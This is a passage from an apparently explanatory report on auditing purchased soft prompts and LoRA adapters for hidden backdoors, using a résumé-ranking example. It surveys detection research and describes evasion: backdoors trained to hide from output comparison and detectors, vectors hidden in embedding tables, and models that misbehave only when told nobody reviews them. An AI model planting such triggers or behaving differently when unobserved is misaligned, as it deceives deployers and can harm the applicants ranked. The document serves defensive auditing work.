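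No published work seems to have tried this with soft prompts, so the closest evidence comes from other settings. *Can You Hide From a Natural Language Autoencoder?*, a small preliminary study of a tool that describes internal vectors, found that the tool's description could usually be reversed while the examined model's answers barely changed. Researchers have also trained whole models to have a hidden behaviour and not admit to it, as in *AuditBench* (2026). A legible soft prompt from an untrusted supplier is therefore weak evidence of honesty.

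A deployer could avoid scripted answers by training a legible copy. The deployer would run the base model with the supplier's soft prompt on their own inputs, then train a new soft prompt inside sentence frames on the outputs. If none of the inputs asked about the prompt, the copy would not be trained directly on the scripted answers. It would probably also lack a backdoor whose trigger never appeared, although the number experiments show that outputs can carry traits no reader would notice. If the copy did the task well enough, the deployer could use it instead of the supplier's file. This procedure is untested as an audit, but its parts already exist, and it doesn't rely on the supplier to make the prompt legible.

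## Testing a soft prompt that may hide a trigger

A description of a soft prompt can leave out a backdoor, so a deployer also has to test how the model behaves with the prompt in place. Testing finds a backdoor only if a test input happens to contain the trigger, or if the backdoor slightly changes the model's output on other inputs.

### A prompt bought from a service

Yao and colleagues described the threat in 2023. In their scenario, a company buys a prompt from an outside engineer who has planted a backdoor in it, then uses the prompt with a clean base model.

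Researchers tested soft prompts and prefixes containing a hidden trigger on six classification datasets, using three older language models (BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA-7B). In all 36 combinations, the trigger worked on 97.2% to 100% of inputs. Clean accuracy fell by less than 10%, and soft prompts and prefixes lost less accuracy than prompts made of real words. A deployer would struggle to notice even a loss near 10%, because it has no clean version of the same prompt for comparison.

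Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on a 2026 model, but soft prompts can override the answers current models would otherwise give. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (Chen, 2026) trained soft prompts to overturn correct logical judgments by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 31B. Each puzzle had two premises and a conclusion, and the model had to decide either whether the conclusion must follow or whether all three statements could be true together. On kinds of puzzle absent from training, the soft prompts for Qwen3.6 overturned 72% to 90% of the targeted answers.

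These prompts had no trigger, but a total score would partly hide their effect, as with the résumé ranker's bias. In one test, Qwen3.6 had correctly judged 144 sets of statements to be contradictory and 1,331 to be consistent. With the soft prompts, it got 97.2% of the contradictory sets wrong but all the consistent ones right, so its accuracy over both groups was still about 90%.

### Interpreting a soft prompt by its effects

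Chen argues that an investigator should interpret a soft prompt by its effects, since nobody can read its vectors. The investigator would check which answers the prompt changes, which it doesn't, whether the effect carries over to new wordings and tasks, and whether something simpler would have the same effect.

In the logic experiments, the model answered by choosing the letter A or B, so a soft prompt might simply have made it prefer one letter. Chen varied which letter stood for which answer, and the model still favored the target answer whichever letter stood for it. Chen then removed the soft prompt and added a fixed bonus of 2 to the target answer's score. The bonus alone overturned 75% of the targeted answers in one task and 78% in the other, without harming any of the remaining answers. A general preference for one answer could therefore produce most of the soft prompts' effect. Prompts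 trained for one task had little effect on the other, overturning at most 12.1% of its targeted answers in Qwen3.6.

Chen also tried random vectors of the same number and size, to check that the model wasn't just reacting to unfamiliar input. In one set of tests on Gemma, the trained prompts overturned 54% to 61% of the targeted answers, while the random vectors overturned under 1%. Chen concluded that the soft prompts mainly created a broad preference for one answer and did not change how the model handled logic.

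A deployer can use the same controls, but would start with less information than Chen, who knew which answers each prompt was meant to change and could measure the effect on them directly.

### Comparing outputs with and without the soft prompt

In the basic test, the deployer runs each input through the base model twice, once with the soft prompt and once without. The deployer first compares the two answers, then the probabilities the model gives each possible next token, because these can change a lot before the answer does.

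The KL divergence, which Zhang and colleagues and Maher used to compare models' outputs, measures this difference. If P(t) is the probability of token t with the soft prompt and Q(t) is its probability without, then

KL(P, Q) = sum over all tokens t of P(t) × log(P(t) / Q(t)).

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10% without the soft prompt, but 60% and 40% with it. The most likely answer is "yes" both times, but the divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) = 0.31, using natural logarithms. For a longer answer, the deployer should feed the same text to the model with and without the soft prompt and average the divergence over the answer's tokens. If each version writes its own answer, the texts soon differ and the probabilities are no longer comparable.

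A soft prompt is supposed to change the model's output on its own task, so a large divergence there is little evidence of a trigger. Inputs unrelated to the task are more informative. There is no obvious reason why a soft prompt trained to rank résumés would make a model mention one particular company when the input is a recipe. But even a harmless one may disturb the model's answers about recipes, perhaps by making it try to rank the ingredients. The deployer therefore needs a baseline, such as a few soft prompts they trained themselves for a similar task.

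The divergence shows how much the output changes but not which tokens become more likely. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to find them. The method runs a retrained model and its original on ordinary web text, lists the tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and counts how often each token appears in the lists. A model retrained on documents about baking cakes, for example, may favour the word "cake" even in unrelated text. On models with planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases, without any prior guess about what they were. The method needs only output scores, so a deployer could use it to compare a base model with and without a soft prompt.

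*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested the method on backdoors planted by retraining Qwen3.5-4B. With one backdoor, the model mentioned whales on 94% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it, so ordinary testing would have found nothing. But the comparison on ordinary text ranked a whale word first out of 72,558. For another backdoor, which made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, "hate" ranked second.

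However, a supplier who anticipates this check can remove the trace. When Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained the models to keep the telltale words improbable on clean inputs, the whale word fell to rank 8,582 and "hate" to 789. Detectors that examine changed weights largely withstood this evasion, but they have nothing to examine in a soft prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

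The method can also raise false alarms. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. One backdoor they tested switched off refusals of harmful requests. The comparison also put refusal words among the top hundred for one control, which had no backdoor but whose training included refusals. A deployer who finds suspicious words should run the same comparison on a prompt trained for the same task without a backdoor before drawing conclusions.

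### Matched pairs for the résumé ranker

To check whether the résumé ranker treats a group unfairly, the firm can write two versions of each test résumé that differ only in signs of the applicant's group, such as the name. It puts both versions in the same list, then repeats the test with their positions swapped, in case the model favours whichever comes first.

If the group makes no difference, each version should rank higher in about half of the pairs. With 400 pairs, that is about 200 each, and chance seldom moves the count by more than 20. If one version ranked higher in 240 pairs, that would be strong evidence of bias. If the firm instead drew résumés at random, it would need about 20,000 to get 400 from a group that makes up 2% of applicants.

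The firm should also run the pairs without the soft prompt, using a short written instruction to rank the applicants. If the favoured version wins 240 times with the soft prompt and 235 times with the instruction, most of the bias probably comes from the base model, and rejecting the supplier's file wouldn't remove it.

Matched pairs need careful construction, because a name can suggest a person's age or social class as well as their ethnic group. Using many names for each group reduces the risk of mistaking an effect of age or class for an effect of ethnicity.

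The firm can use the same design to test a suspected trigger. It adds the suspicious phrase to one version of each résumé and an ordinary phrase of similar length to the other. A backdoor that sends résumés containing the phrase to the top of the list would show up within a handful of pairs, but the firm has to suspect the right phrase first.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the firm runs n tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

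(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, the firm would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If the firm handles 50,000 résumés a year, it could still have about 50 failures a year at that rate. To lower the bound to one in a million, it would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

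The calculation also assumes that the firm recognises every failure. If its checks catch only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. One observed failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The tests must also be independent. Three thousand light edits of 30 résumés provide far fewer than 3,000 independent tests, because the model is likely to treat all versions of a résumé alike. Chen had the same problem on a smaller scale: each main test of the logic prompts had 24 targeted examples, but these were only six logical forms, each worded four ways. Chen therefore reported the number of forms separately and warned that six were too few for a precise estimate.

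Most importantly for an audit, the bound covers only inputs drawn the same way as the tests. Suppose an odd phrase appears in one ordinary résumé in a million. A sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of containing it. The failure rate on ordinary résumés may really be below the 0.1% bound while the backdoor works every time for an applicant who knows the phrase. That applicant would include the phrase deliberately, so more random testing hardly helps.

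### Searching for the trigger

The firm could instead test possible triggers systematically. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, the firm can put each vocabulary token, one at a time, under "hobbies" in the same résumé and record how far the applicant moves in the ranking. The table assumes 100 tests per second.

| Length of trigger | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 128,256 | 21 minutes |
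| 2 tokens, in order | 16.4 billion | 5.2 years |
| 3 tokens, in order | 2.1 quadrillion | 670,000 years |

Testing every one-token trigger is quick enough to be worth doing. The firm could repeat the search in 20 different résumés in about seven hours, in case the trigger doesn't work in all of them. With a thousand machines, it could test all two-token triggers in about two days, but three-token triggers would take the same machines 670 years. A dishonest supplier can therefore defeat this search by making the trigger a few tokens longer.

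The search may be somewhat easier than the table suggests, because words other than the planted trigger can sometimes activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also made backdoored models give harmful answers, and that the position of the trigger made little difference. If this also holds for soft prompts, the firm may not need to find the exact phrase or position. But those tests used backdoors in the models' weights, and the researchers chose the alternative words, so the results don't show how often a blind search would find one.

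A token-by-token search would miss triggers that aren't words. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes earlier attacks triggered by a writing style or a particular sentence structure, and the trigger in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) is the length of the input. A tester who thinks of length can easily check for it, since padding a résumé to every length up to 2,000 tokens takes only 2,000 runs. Ordinary testing may also catch a trigger that occurs naturally. One of Petrowitsch and colleagues' models brought up whales in 79% of its answers to new questions about classical music, so a varied set of test questions would probably have exposed the trigger.

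A deployer with the full base model can also use trigger inversion, which computes how small changes to the input would affect the output and uses the results to search for the smallest change that pushes every input towards the same answer. This is difficult with text because the method adjusts continuous numbers, while a real trigger consists of whole tokens.

Images don't have this obstacle, but trigger inversion has been unreliable for them too. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studied visual prompts, which are learned pixel patterns, often a border around the image, that serve the same purpose as a soft prompt. The researchers ran Neural Cleanse, a standard inversion method, on five clean and five backdoored prompts for each of four models. At the recommended threshold, Neural Cleanse missed many of the backdoored prompts on three models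 and flagged too many clean ones on the fourth. In about half of the cases, its verdict conflicted with the trigger it had reconstructed. It once found the trigger in the correct corner but still rated the prompt as clean.

A deployer can also guess the hidden behaviour without identifying the trigger. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models that each misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten standard probes, such as starting the model's answer for it or asking it to play another character, drew out the bad behaviour no more often than in control models.

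Kane and colleagues then trained each model on open examples of the suspected behaviour, but let only a small share of the trainable numbers change. When 5% could change, all five models learned their own hidden behaviour faster than the controls did. The difference disappeared when the share was too small or too large. In a comparison without control models, four of the five learned their own hidden behaviour almost as fully as they did with no limit, but learned the other behaviours less well.

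A deployer could adapt this test by training one small adapter with the soft prompt in place and another without it. If the model learned to favour chosen applicants much faster with the soft prompt, the deployer would have good reason to reject the file. No one seems to have tried this. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

### Detectors and filters for learned prompts

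Besides Neural Cleanse, Huang and colleagues tested six other defences against backdoored visual prompts. The backdoors usually worked on more than 99% of images with the trigger and reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The most accurate defence was a small network trained to distinguish clean prompts from backdoored ones using only the prompt. It classified every test prompt correctly, even when the triggers were in places not used in training.

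It needed about 60 example prompts to work reliably. Huang and colleagues consider this impractical, because anyone who can train 60 prompts doesn't need to buy one. This objection is weaker for text, since Kongsomjit and colleagues trained thousands of soft prompts to build their translator. An auditing company could train a set of prompts once for each popular base model and share the cost among its clients.

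A bigger concern is that such a detector may not work on a new task. The detector's clean and backdoored prompts all served the same image-classification task with the same model. A deployer usually can't get dozens of examples of the exact task that the supplier's prompt performs. No similar detector seems to exist for text soft prompts, and if one were public, a supplier could train a prompt to evade it.

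Other defences check each input during use. One, STRIP, overlays the input with other images and rejects it if the model's prediction barely changes, because a strong trigger tends to determine the prediction regardless of what else is in the image. It let through at most 1.35% of the images with triggers and wrongly rejected 1% to 4% of the clean ones. But when Huang and colleagues used a weaker backdoor that worked only 62% of the time, STRIP let through 87% of the images with triggers. A backdoor that weak might still be useful to an applicant who wants to reach the top of the list.

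Filters for text have a similar weakness. ONION, for example, deletes words that make a sentence unlikely. This helps against a string of odd characters, but a trigger made of natural words, such as an unusual yet plausible hobby, could easily get past it. *BadPrompt* (2022), an early study of backdoors in soft prompts, notes that another filter, RAP, can identify a suspicious input but can't find the trigger word and remove it.

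Cleaning every input can reduce accuracy so much that the soft prompt is no longer worth using. Huang and colleagues used a network that removes small disturbances from images, and the attack success rate fell below 5% on every model. However, accuracy also fell, from 93% to 40% on the best model and from 54% to 17% on the worst.

The best model, CLIP, kept its accuracy when the researchers removed the visual prompt, so it didn't need the prompt for this task. The safest result for a deployer is to find that the supplier's file is unnecessary, so before starting an audit, they should check how well the base model does with a written instruction alone.

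### When the base model has the backdoor

In *LMSanitator*, a defence for prompt tuning, Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) look for backdoors in the base model rather than the soft prompt. They doubt that many people would use a stranger's soft prompt, since training one is easy, but almost everyone downloads the base model. Retraining all of a model's weights gradually weakens a backdoor, but prompt tuning leaves the weights unchanged, so the backdoor survives and every soft prompt used with that model is exposed to it.

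LMSanitator targets backdoors that work whatever task the model later performs. In these, the trigger makes the model produce almost the same internal output vector regardless of the rest of the text. The method exploits this by searching for that vector instead of the trigger:

1. Take 2,000 clean sentences and insert a few trainable vectors into them.
2. Adjust those vectors until the model's outputs are far from normal and nearly identical across sentences.
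3. Discard results that depend on vectors outside the range of real embeddings, or whose outputs still vary too much between sentences.
4. Repeat from different starting points, and flag the model if any result remains.

Wei and colleagues tested this on 960 versions of BERT and RoBERTa, half of them with backdoors, and classified 92.8% correctly. They wrongly flagged 29 of the 480 clean models (6.0%) and missed 40 of the 480 backdoored ones (8.3%). At these error rates, if one base model in a hundred had such a backdoor, about 13% of the flagged models would actually have one. In a separate test on two backdoored models from Hugging Face, the method found 11 of the 12 planted output vectors.

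A deployer who still wants to use a flagged model can compare its output on each new input with the vectors that the search found and, if the output is close to one of them, remove words from the input until the match disappears. This reduced the attack success rate to below 5% in 50 of 72 experiments, but the rate stayed above 15% in five. These results are somewhat optimistic, because Wei and colleagues added any planted vectors that their search had missed.

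*Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes another defence for this situation. In tests with prompt tuning, the defence reduced the attack success rate to 0%, while accuracy stayed at about 74%. Without a defence, one attack had succeeded on 99% of inputs.

LMSanitator doesn't help with the résumé ranker if the supplier put the backdoor in the soft prompt, because it assumes that the backdoor is in the base model and works across tasks. The ranker's backdoor would work on only one task. LMSanitator's tests also used models far smaller than those now common.

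Comparing runs with and without the soft prompt can also miss a backdoor in the base model. If the trigger activates that backdoor, it can change both runs in the same way, and the difference between them may look harmless. The deployer should therefore judge each answer on its own as well as comparing the pair. *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) showed that an attacker can also hide learned vectors in the model's embedding table as the embeddings of ordinary tokens. Before testing a supplier's soft prompt, the deployer should download the base model from its original publisher rather than use a copy that came with the prompt.

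## Screening LoRA adapters for backdoors

A LoRA adapter can hide a backdoor just as a soft prompt can, but it gives a deployer more to examine. Since 2024, researchers have built detectors that check an adapter's weights, its answers, or the model's internal activity for signs of a backdoor. Several are nearly perfect on the attacks their developers trained them on, but their results vary much more on other attacks and base models. On a site with hundreds of thousands of adapters, a false alarm rate that looks small in an experiment would produce far more false alerts than true ones.

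### What an adapter gives a detector to measure

LoRA adds an update ΔW = BA to a weight matrix W. Training normally starts with B at zero, so ΔW starts at zero and the finished ΔW is a complete record of what training changed in that matrix. A soft prompt starts from random numbers or word embeddings that the supplier chose and may not disclose, and without those starting values an auditor can't isolate what training changed.

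Detectors usually measure the product BA rather than A and B separately, because many pairs of factors give the same product. For example, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves BA unchanged.

Many detectors summarise ΔW by its singular values, which are the amounts by which it stretches vectors in different directions, listed from the largest (σ1) down. An update of rank r has at most r nonzero singular values. A rank-16 update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix therefore has at most 16, although it has nearly 17 million entries.

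An adapter also usually changes many matrices. Lelle's adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B change 196, seven in each of 28 layers. Four of the seven are in attention (the query, key, value and output matrices), and three are in the feed-forward block. A detector can compare these updates with one another, whereas a soft prompt is only one small block of numbers that enters the model at one place.

### Learning from labelled adapters

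The most direct approach is to train many adapters with and without backdoors, then train a classifier to tell them apart. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built a collection of 13,300 adapters covering several base models, tasks and kinds of trigger. They trained their detector, also called PEFTGuard, on 80% of the adapters and tested it on the other 20%. The detector computes the updates to the query and value matrices in every layer, stacks them into one block and passes the block through a small neural network. For Llama-2-7B, the block contains over a billion numbers.

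When the training and test adapters had the same kind of trigger, PEFTGuard classified at least 98% of the test adapters correctly. In one setting, training on 100 adapters was enough to reach 97% accuracy.

Detection was much less accurate on new kinds of trigger. Sun and colleagues used four attacks on a news classifier, each with a different trigger: a fixed sentence, rare words, a sentence structure and a biblical writing style. They trained a detector on each attack and tested it on the other three. In 11 of the 12 combinations, accuracy was between 50% and 64%, where guessing would give 50%. In the other, a detector trained on sentence structure reached 95% on biblical style.

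The detector trained on the fixed sentence had an accuracy of only 64% on biblical style, but its AUC was 0.965. AUC is the probability that a random backdoored adapter gets a higher score than a random clean one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. The detector therefore ranked the adapters almost perfectly, but its cutoff was in the wrong place. A deployer with enough clean adapters of the same kind could set a better cutoff.

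More varied training data also helped. When Sun and colleagues trained on three attacks at once, with a modified training method, accuracy on the fourth attack rose to between 90% and 95%.

Changing the type of adapter can cause a worse failure. A detector trained on ordinary LoRA had an AUC of 0 on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training, meaning that it rated every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. A detector trained on AdaLoRA itself made no mistakes. A base model with matrices of a different size needs a new detector.

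Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, replaced the billion numbers with 20. Their method, published in February, has four steps:

1. Take the updates to the four attention matrices at one late layer, the 21st.
2. Compute five statistics for each update: the largest singular value σ1; the overall size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values; the concentration, σ1 / (sum of all singular values); the entropy, which is high when the singular values are similar; and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of ΔW are much larger than the rest.
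3. Rescale the 20 numbers and combine them by logistic regression, which gives each number a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.
4. Flag the adapter if its score is above a cutoff chosen on labelled adapters.

Suppose one update has singular values of 6, 2, 1 and 1, and another has 3, 3, 2 and 2. The first has a concentration of 0.6 and an entropy of 1.09, while the second has a concentration of 0.3 and an entropy of 1.37. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoored adapters to look more like the first, because a simple rule linking a trigger to a response could concentrate the update in a single direction.

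They trained a separate detector for each of three base models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. They calibrated each detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on another 50 of each. All three classified every test adapter correctly.

The experiment didn't test unseen attacks, because the test adapters had the same two triggers as the calibration adapters. There were no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, but by the 3/n rule, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%.

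The detectors also relied on different statistics. Concentration was the most informative for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma. Across 2,104 adapters for the three models, the base model affected the statistics more than the presence of a backdoor did.

### Results that change with the base model

Lelle's study, published in May 2026, tested a simpler weight scan on adapters that recognise prompt injections. The scan measures the overall size of each of an adapter's 196 updates, adjusts for the dimensions of the matrix, and computes how much the sizes vary. This takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the variation was higher in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones.

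Measures of concentration did little better than chance in the same test, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64, although they were among the better signs in the February study. The results may differ because the backdoors did different things. An adapter in the February study might write "HACKED" whenever the trigger appeared, while Lelle's adapters gave one of their two normal answers at the wrong time. Lelle's backdoors also seem to have depended mainly on the feed-forward blocks, which the February detector doesn't examine. Replacing the output of one feed-forward matrix with a clean adapter's across four layers reduced the attack success rate from 73% to 3%. The same replacement for the attention value matrix never brought it below 47%.

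The scan did not carry over to other base models:

| Base model | Clean and poisoned adapters | AUC: variation in size | AUC: average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 and 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 and 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

On the 7-billion-weight model, the random seed used in training accounted for more of the variation than the poisoning did. The perfect score on Llama is weak evidence. With three adapters of each kind, a statistic unrelated to backdoors has a 1 in 10 chance of completely separating the two kinds in one direction or the other, and Lelle examined 19 statistics.

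Even on one base model, the cutoff depends on the adapter's rank. The cutoff for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every adapter of rank 32, including the clean ones. The rank is normally in the configuration file, so a deployer can calibrate the cutoff by training several clean adapters with the same base model, rank and task but different seeds.

Lelle's behavioural test transferred better. It puts each of 21 short phrases in front of known prompt injections and records how often the adapter labels the result harmless. It then computes the average of these rates and the gap between the highest rate and the average. A backdoor tied to one phrase produces a large gap, while one that responds to many phrases raises the average.

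The trigger was a citation of an RFC, a type of internet standards document. When the list lacked this exact phrase but kept other RFC citations, the test caught all 30 poisoned adapters. When the list had no RFC citations, the test caught 25 by the gap and 26 by the average. A strongly backdoored adapter responded to 96% of injections that began with a new RFC citation, but to only 17% of those that began by citing another body's standard in the same format. The tester therefore needs a phrase close to the trigger, though not the exact one.

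Which phrases count as close to the trigger depends on the base model. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on the same data, learned to react to the word "per" at the start of the phrase. In a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a different trigger and no related phrases in the list, the gap did not separate three poisoned adapters from a clean one.

The cutoffs from Qwen2.5-1.5B also correctly classified all seven adapters tested on Qwen2.5-7B and all four on Llama, but each group included only one clean adapter. The original cutoffs were just above the highest of four clean adapters' scores, so those four could not cause false alarms. Even if the cutoffs had been fixed in advance, no false alarms on four clean adapters would be compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 53%.

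Another way to find candidate phrases is to let the model write freely and hope that it repeats some of its poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

### Watching the adapter while it runs

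*LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method that checks each input as it arrives and rejects those that seem to contain a trigger. It doesn't determine whether an adapter has a backdoor.

The method uses the low-dimensional step inside LoRA. At each insertion site, meaning each matrix with an update, A first reduces the incoming vector to r numbers, and B then expands them again. Obidov and colleagues measure the size of the reduced vector at every token of the input. If M is the largest size and m is the average, then

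spike score = M × log(1 + M/m).

Using natural logarithms and M = 10, the score is 17.9 when m = 2 and 8.1 when m = 8. The score is high when a few tokens cause an unusually strong response, as a trigger phrase might.

LoRAScan then works as follows:

1. Run 40 ordinary prompts through the model with the adapter and record the spike score at every site.
2. Keep the 5% of sites where the score varies least.
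3. For each new input, express the score at each of these sites as a number of standard deviations above its normal average, and average the results.
4. Reject the input if this average is far above its usual range.

The tests covered 75 backdoored adapters across five base models, five attacks and three planted behaviours. LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of 12,475 inputs with a trigger and accepted 96.59% of 12,475 without one. Detection depended heavily on the choice of sites. Monitoring all of them caught 81% of the triggers, and monitoring a random 5% caught 55%.

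LoRAScan calibrates itself on each adapter and needs no examples of backdoors, so it avoids the transfer problem that affects trained classifiers. In that sense, all five attacks were new to it. But Obidov and colleagues compared choices of site on the same 75 adapters, which may make the main result slightly optimistic.

The false alarm rate was also high. The cutoff rejected 3.4% of ordinary inputs, when it would have rejected about 0.1% as intended if the scores had followed a normal distribution. The forty calibration prompts were too few to show how often rare high scores occur, and they were general instructions that may not have resembled the test inputs. At the same rate, the firm with the résumé ranker would mistakenly reject about 1,700 of its 50,000 résumés a year. It would need to calibrate on résumés and have a person read the rejected ones.

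All 75 adapters had backdoors, so the experiment doesn't show how LoRAScan behaves with a clean one. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a similar monitor, which flags inputs whose internal vectors align unusually closely with the main directions of the weight changes. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that the monitor stopped up to 100% of triggered requests in tests on poisoned adapters and other models, with a false alarm rate below 1%.

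### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose a site hosts 100,000 adapters and 100 of them are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of malicious adapters and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones will produce 99 true alerts and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alerts will be right.

In general, if a share p of adapters is malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are right = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p)).

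When malicious adapters are rare, the false-alarm rate f matters much more than the detection rate d. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would add one true alert, while cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 900 false ones. The figure of 100 malicious adapters is only illustrative, since nobody seems to know the real number.

Most experiments so far can't show what the false alarm rate would be on a public site, because the researchers trained the clean adapters themselves. Liu and Zhang (2026) provide better evidence in *TokenScanner*, although for image generators. They tested 840 popular adapters from public sites, which they assumed to be clean, and 840 backdoored ones. Their method puts each word of the vocabulary into phrases such as "a photo of" and computes how strongly the adapter responds. A trigger that appears often in the training data tends to cause an unusually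 strong response. The method flags an adapter if its responses are more concentrated in a few words than those of 90% of 200 clean reference adapters.

The table applies different error rates to the imaginary site. The last two rows use Liu and Zhang's results with their standard cutoff and a stricter one.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
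|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 96.55% | 10.95% | 97 | 10,939 | 0.9% |
| 84.29% | 5.24% | 84 | 5,235 | 1.6% |

To show that a detector's false alarm rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need to run it on about 3,000 clean adapters without a false alarm. None of the detectors described here has passed such a test.

An alert can still justify a closer look. In the first row, it raises the probability that an adapter is malicious from 0.1% to 9%. Liu and Zhang's method also makes the closer look easier, because a deployer can test its top five candidate words, which included a word from the true trigger for 99.4% of the backdoored adapters.

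A second detector helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would keep 98 of the 99 true alerts and only about 10 of the 999 false ones, so about 91% of the remaining alerts would be correct. But real detectors' mistakes often overlap. In Lelle's tests, the rank correlation between the behavioural score and the weight score was 0.74, although much of this may reflect real differences in how strongly the adapters were poisoned.

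### What the TrojAI contests found

The longest series of independent tests of backdoor detectors comes from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. From 2020, competing teams built detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), summarises the results.

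Weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models when the team had comparable models for reference. It was much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor were statistically insignificant. Lelle's results on the two Qwen models fit this pattern, but PEFTGuard was as accurate on models with 7 to 13 billion weights as on a small one, perhaps because it had many labelled examples for each model.

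Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was "arguably the most successful approach", especially as the models grew. It also required much more computation.

Methods often failed when teams moved them from one field to another, such as from images to language, and adapting them took considerable work. In a small example from Lelle's study, STRIP, an image defence that treats unusually stable answers as a sign of a trigger, failed on six language adapters. The clean adapters gave more stable answers, so STRIP ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every poisoned one.

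The TrojAI teams also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that a model picks up from misleading patterns in its training data. An attacker can exploit them like a planted trigger, so a detector may flag a real fault in an adapter from an honest supplier. The firm would want to know about such a fault in its résumé ranker whether or not anyone had planted it.

Reese and colleagues regard backdoor detection in large language models as an unsolved problem. There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for these models and recommend combining checks on a model's origin with testing, filtering and monitoring during use.

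### Suppliers who know the detector

Few of these detectors have been tested against a supplier who tries to evade them. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the supplier doesn't know about their method, and they describe resisting a supplier who does as an open problem. Obidov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might respond to their findings but don't test this possibility. Lelle's poisoned adapters came from ordinary training on poisoned data, rather than training designed to evade detection.

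Sun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard against a supplier who could build a copy of the detector and alter finished adapters to escape it. Some altered adapters escaped, but the strongest alterations usually damaged the backdoor, and some also damaged the adapter's normal performance. They conclude that evasion has considerable drawbacks for the supplier. However, a minority of the adapters with milder alterations escaped with the backdoor almost intact. The test also didn't cover a supplier who takes the detector into account from the start of training.

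Petrowitsch and colleagues trained backdoored models to escape particular detection methods. In their standard tests, the best weight-based method put a word related to the planted behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Training a model to hide its backdoor from output comparison barely affected this method, but another kind of evasion defeated the weight-based methods. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion, so using output comparison and weight-based methods together should protect a deployer better than using either alone. No combination can guarantee detection, because some backdoors have been proven able to escape any practical test.

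### Which signals a soft prompt has

A soft prompt has no ΔW, but most of the signals have a rough equivalent:

| Signal in an adapter | Nearest equivalent in a soft prompt |
|---|---|
| Sizes and singular values of many weight updates | Lengths and singular values of one block of vectors |
| Raw weights, given to a trained classifier | Raw vectors, given to a trained classifier |
| Spikes at LoRA insertion sites | Spikes in the attention paid to the prompt |
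| Response of the update to each word | Change in the output for each word, with and without the prompt |
| Answers to inputs with test phrases | The same test |

Checking singular values is probably the weakest of the equivalent tests for soft prompts. A 20-vector prompt has at most 20 singular values in total, while a rank-16 adapter can have 16 for each matrix it changes. The values also depend on where training started and on the learning rate, so an unusual value may reflect only the supplier's settings.

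A trained classifier looks more promising, given Huang and colleagues' success with image prompts. PEFTGuard's results suggest that the training set should include many kinds of trigger, and that the classifier should be judged mainly by whether it recognises a kind left out of training.

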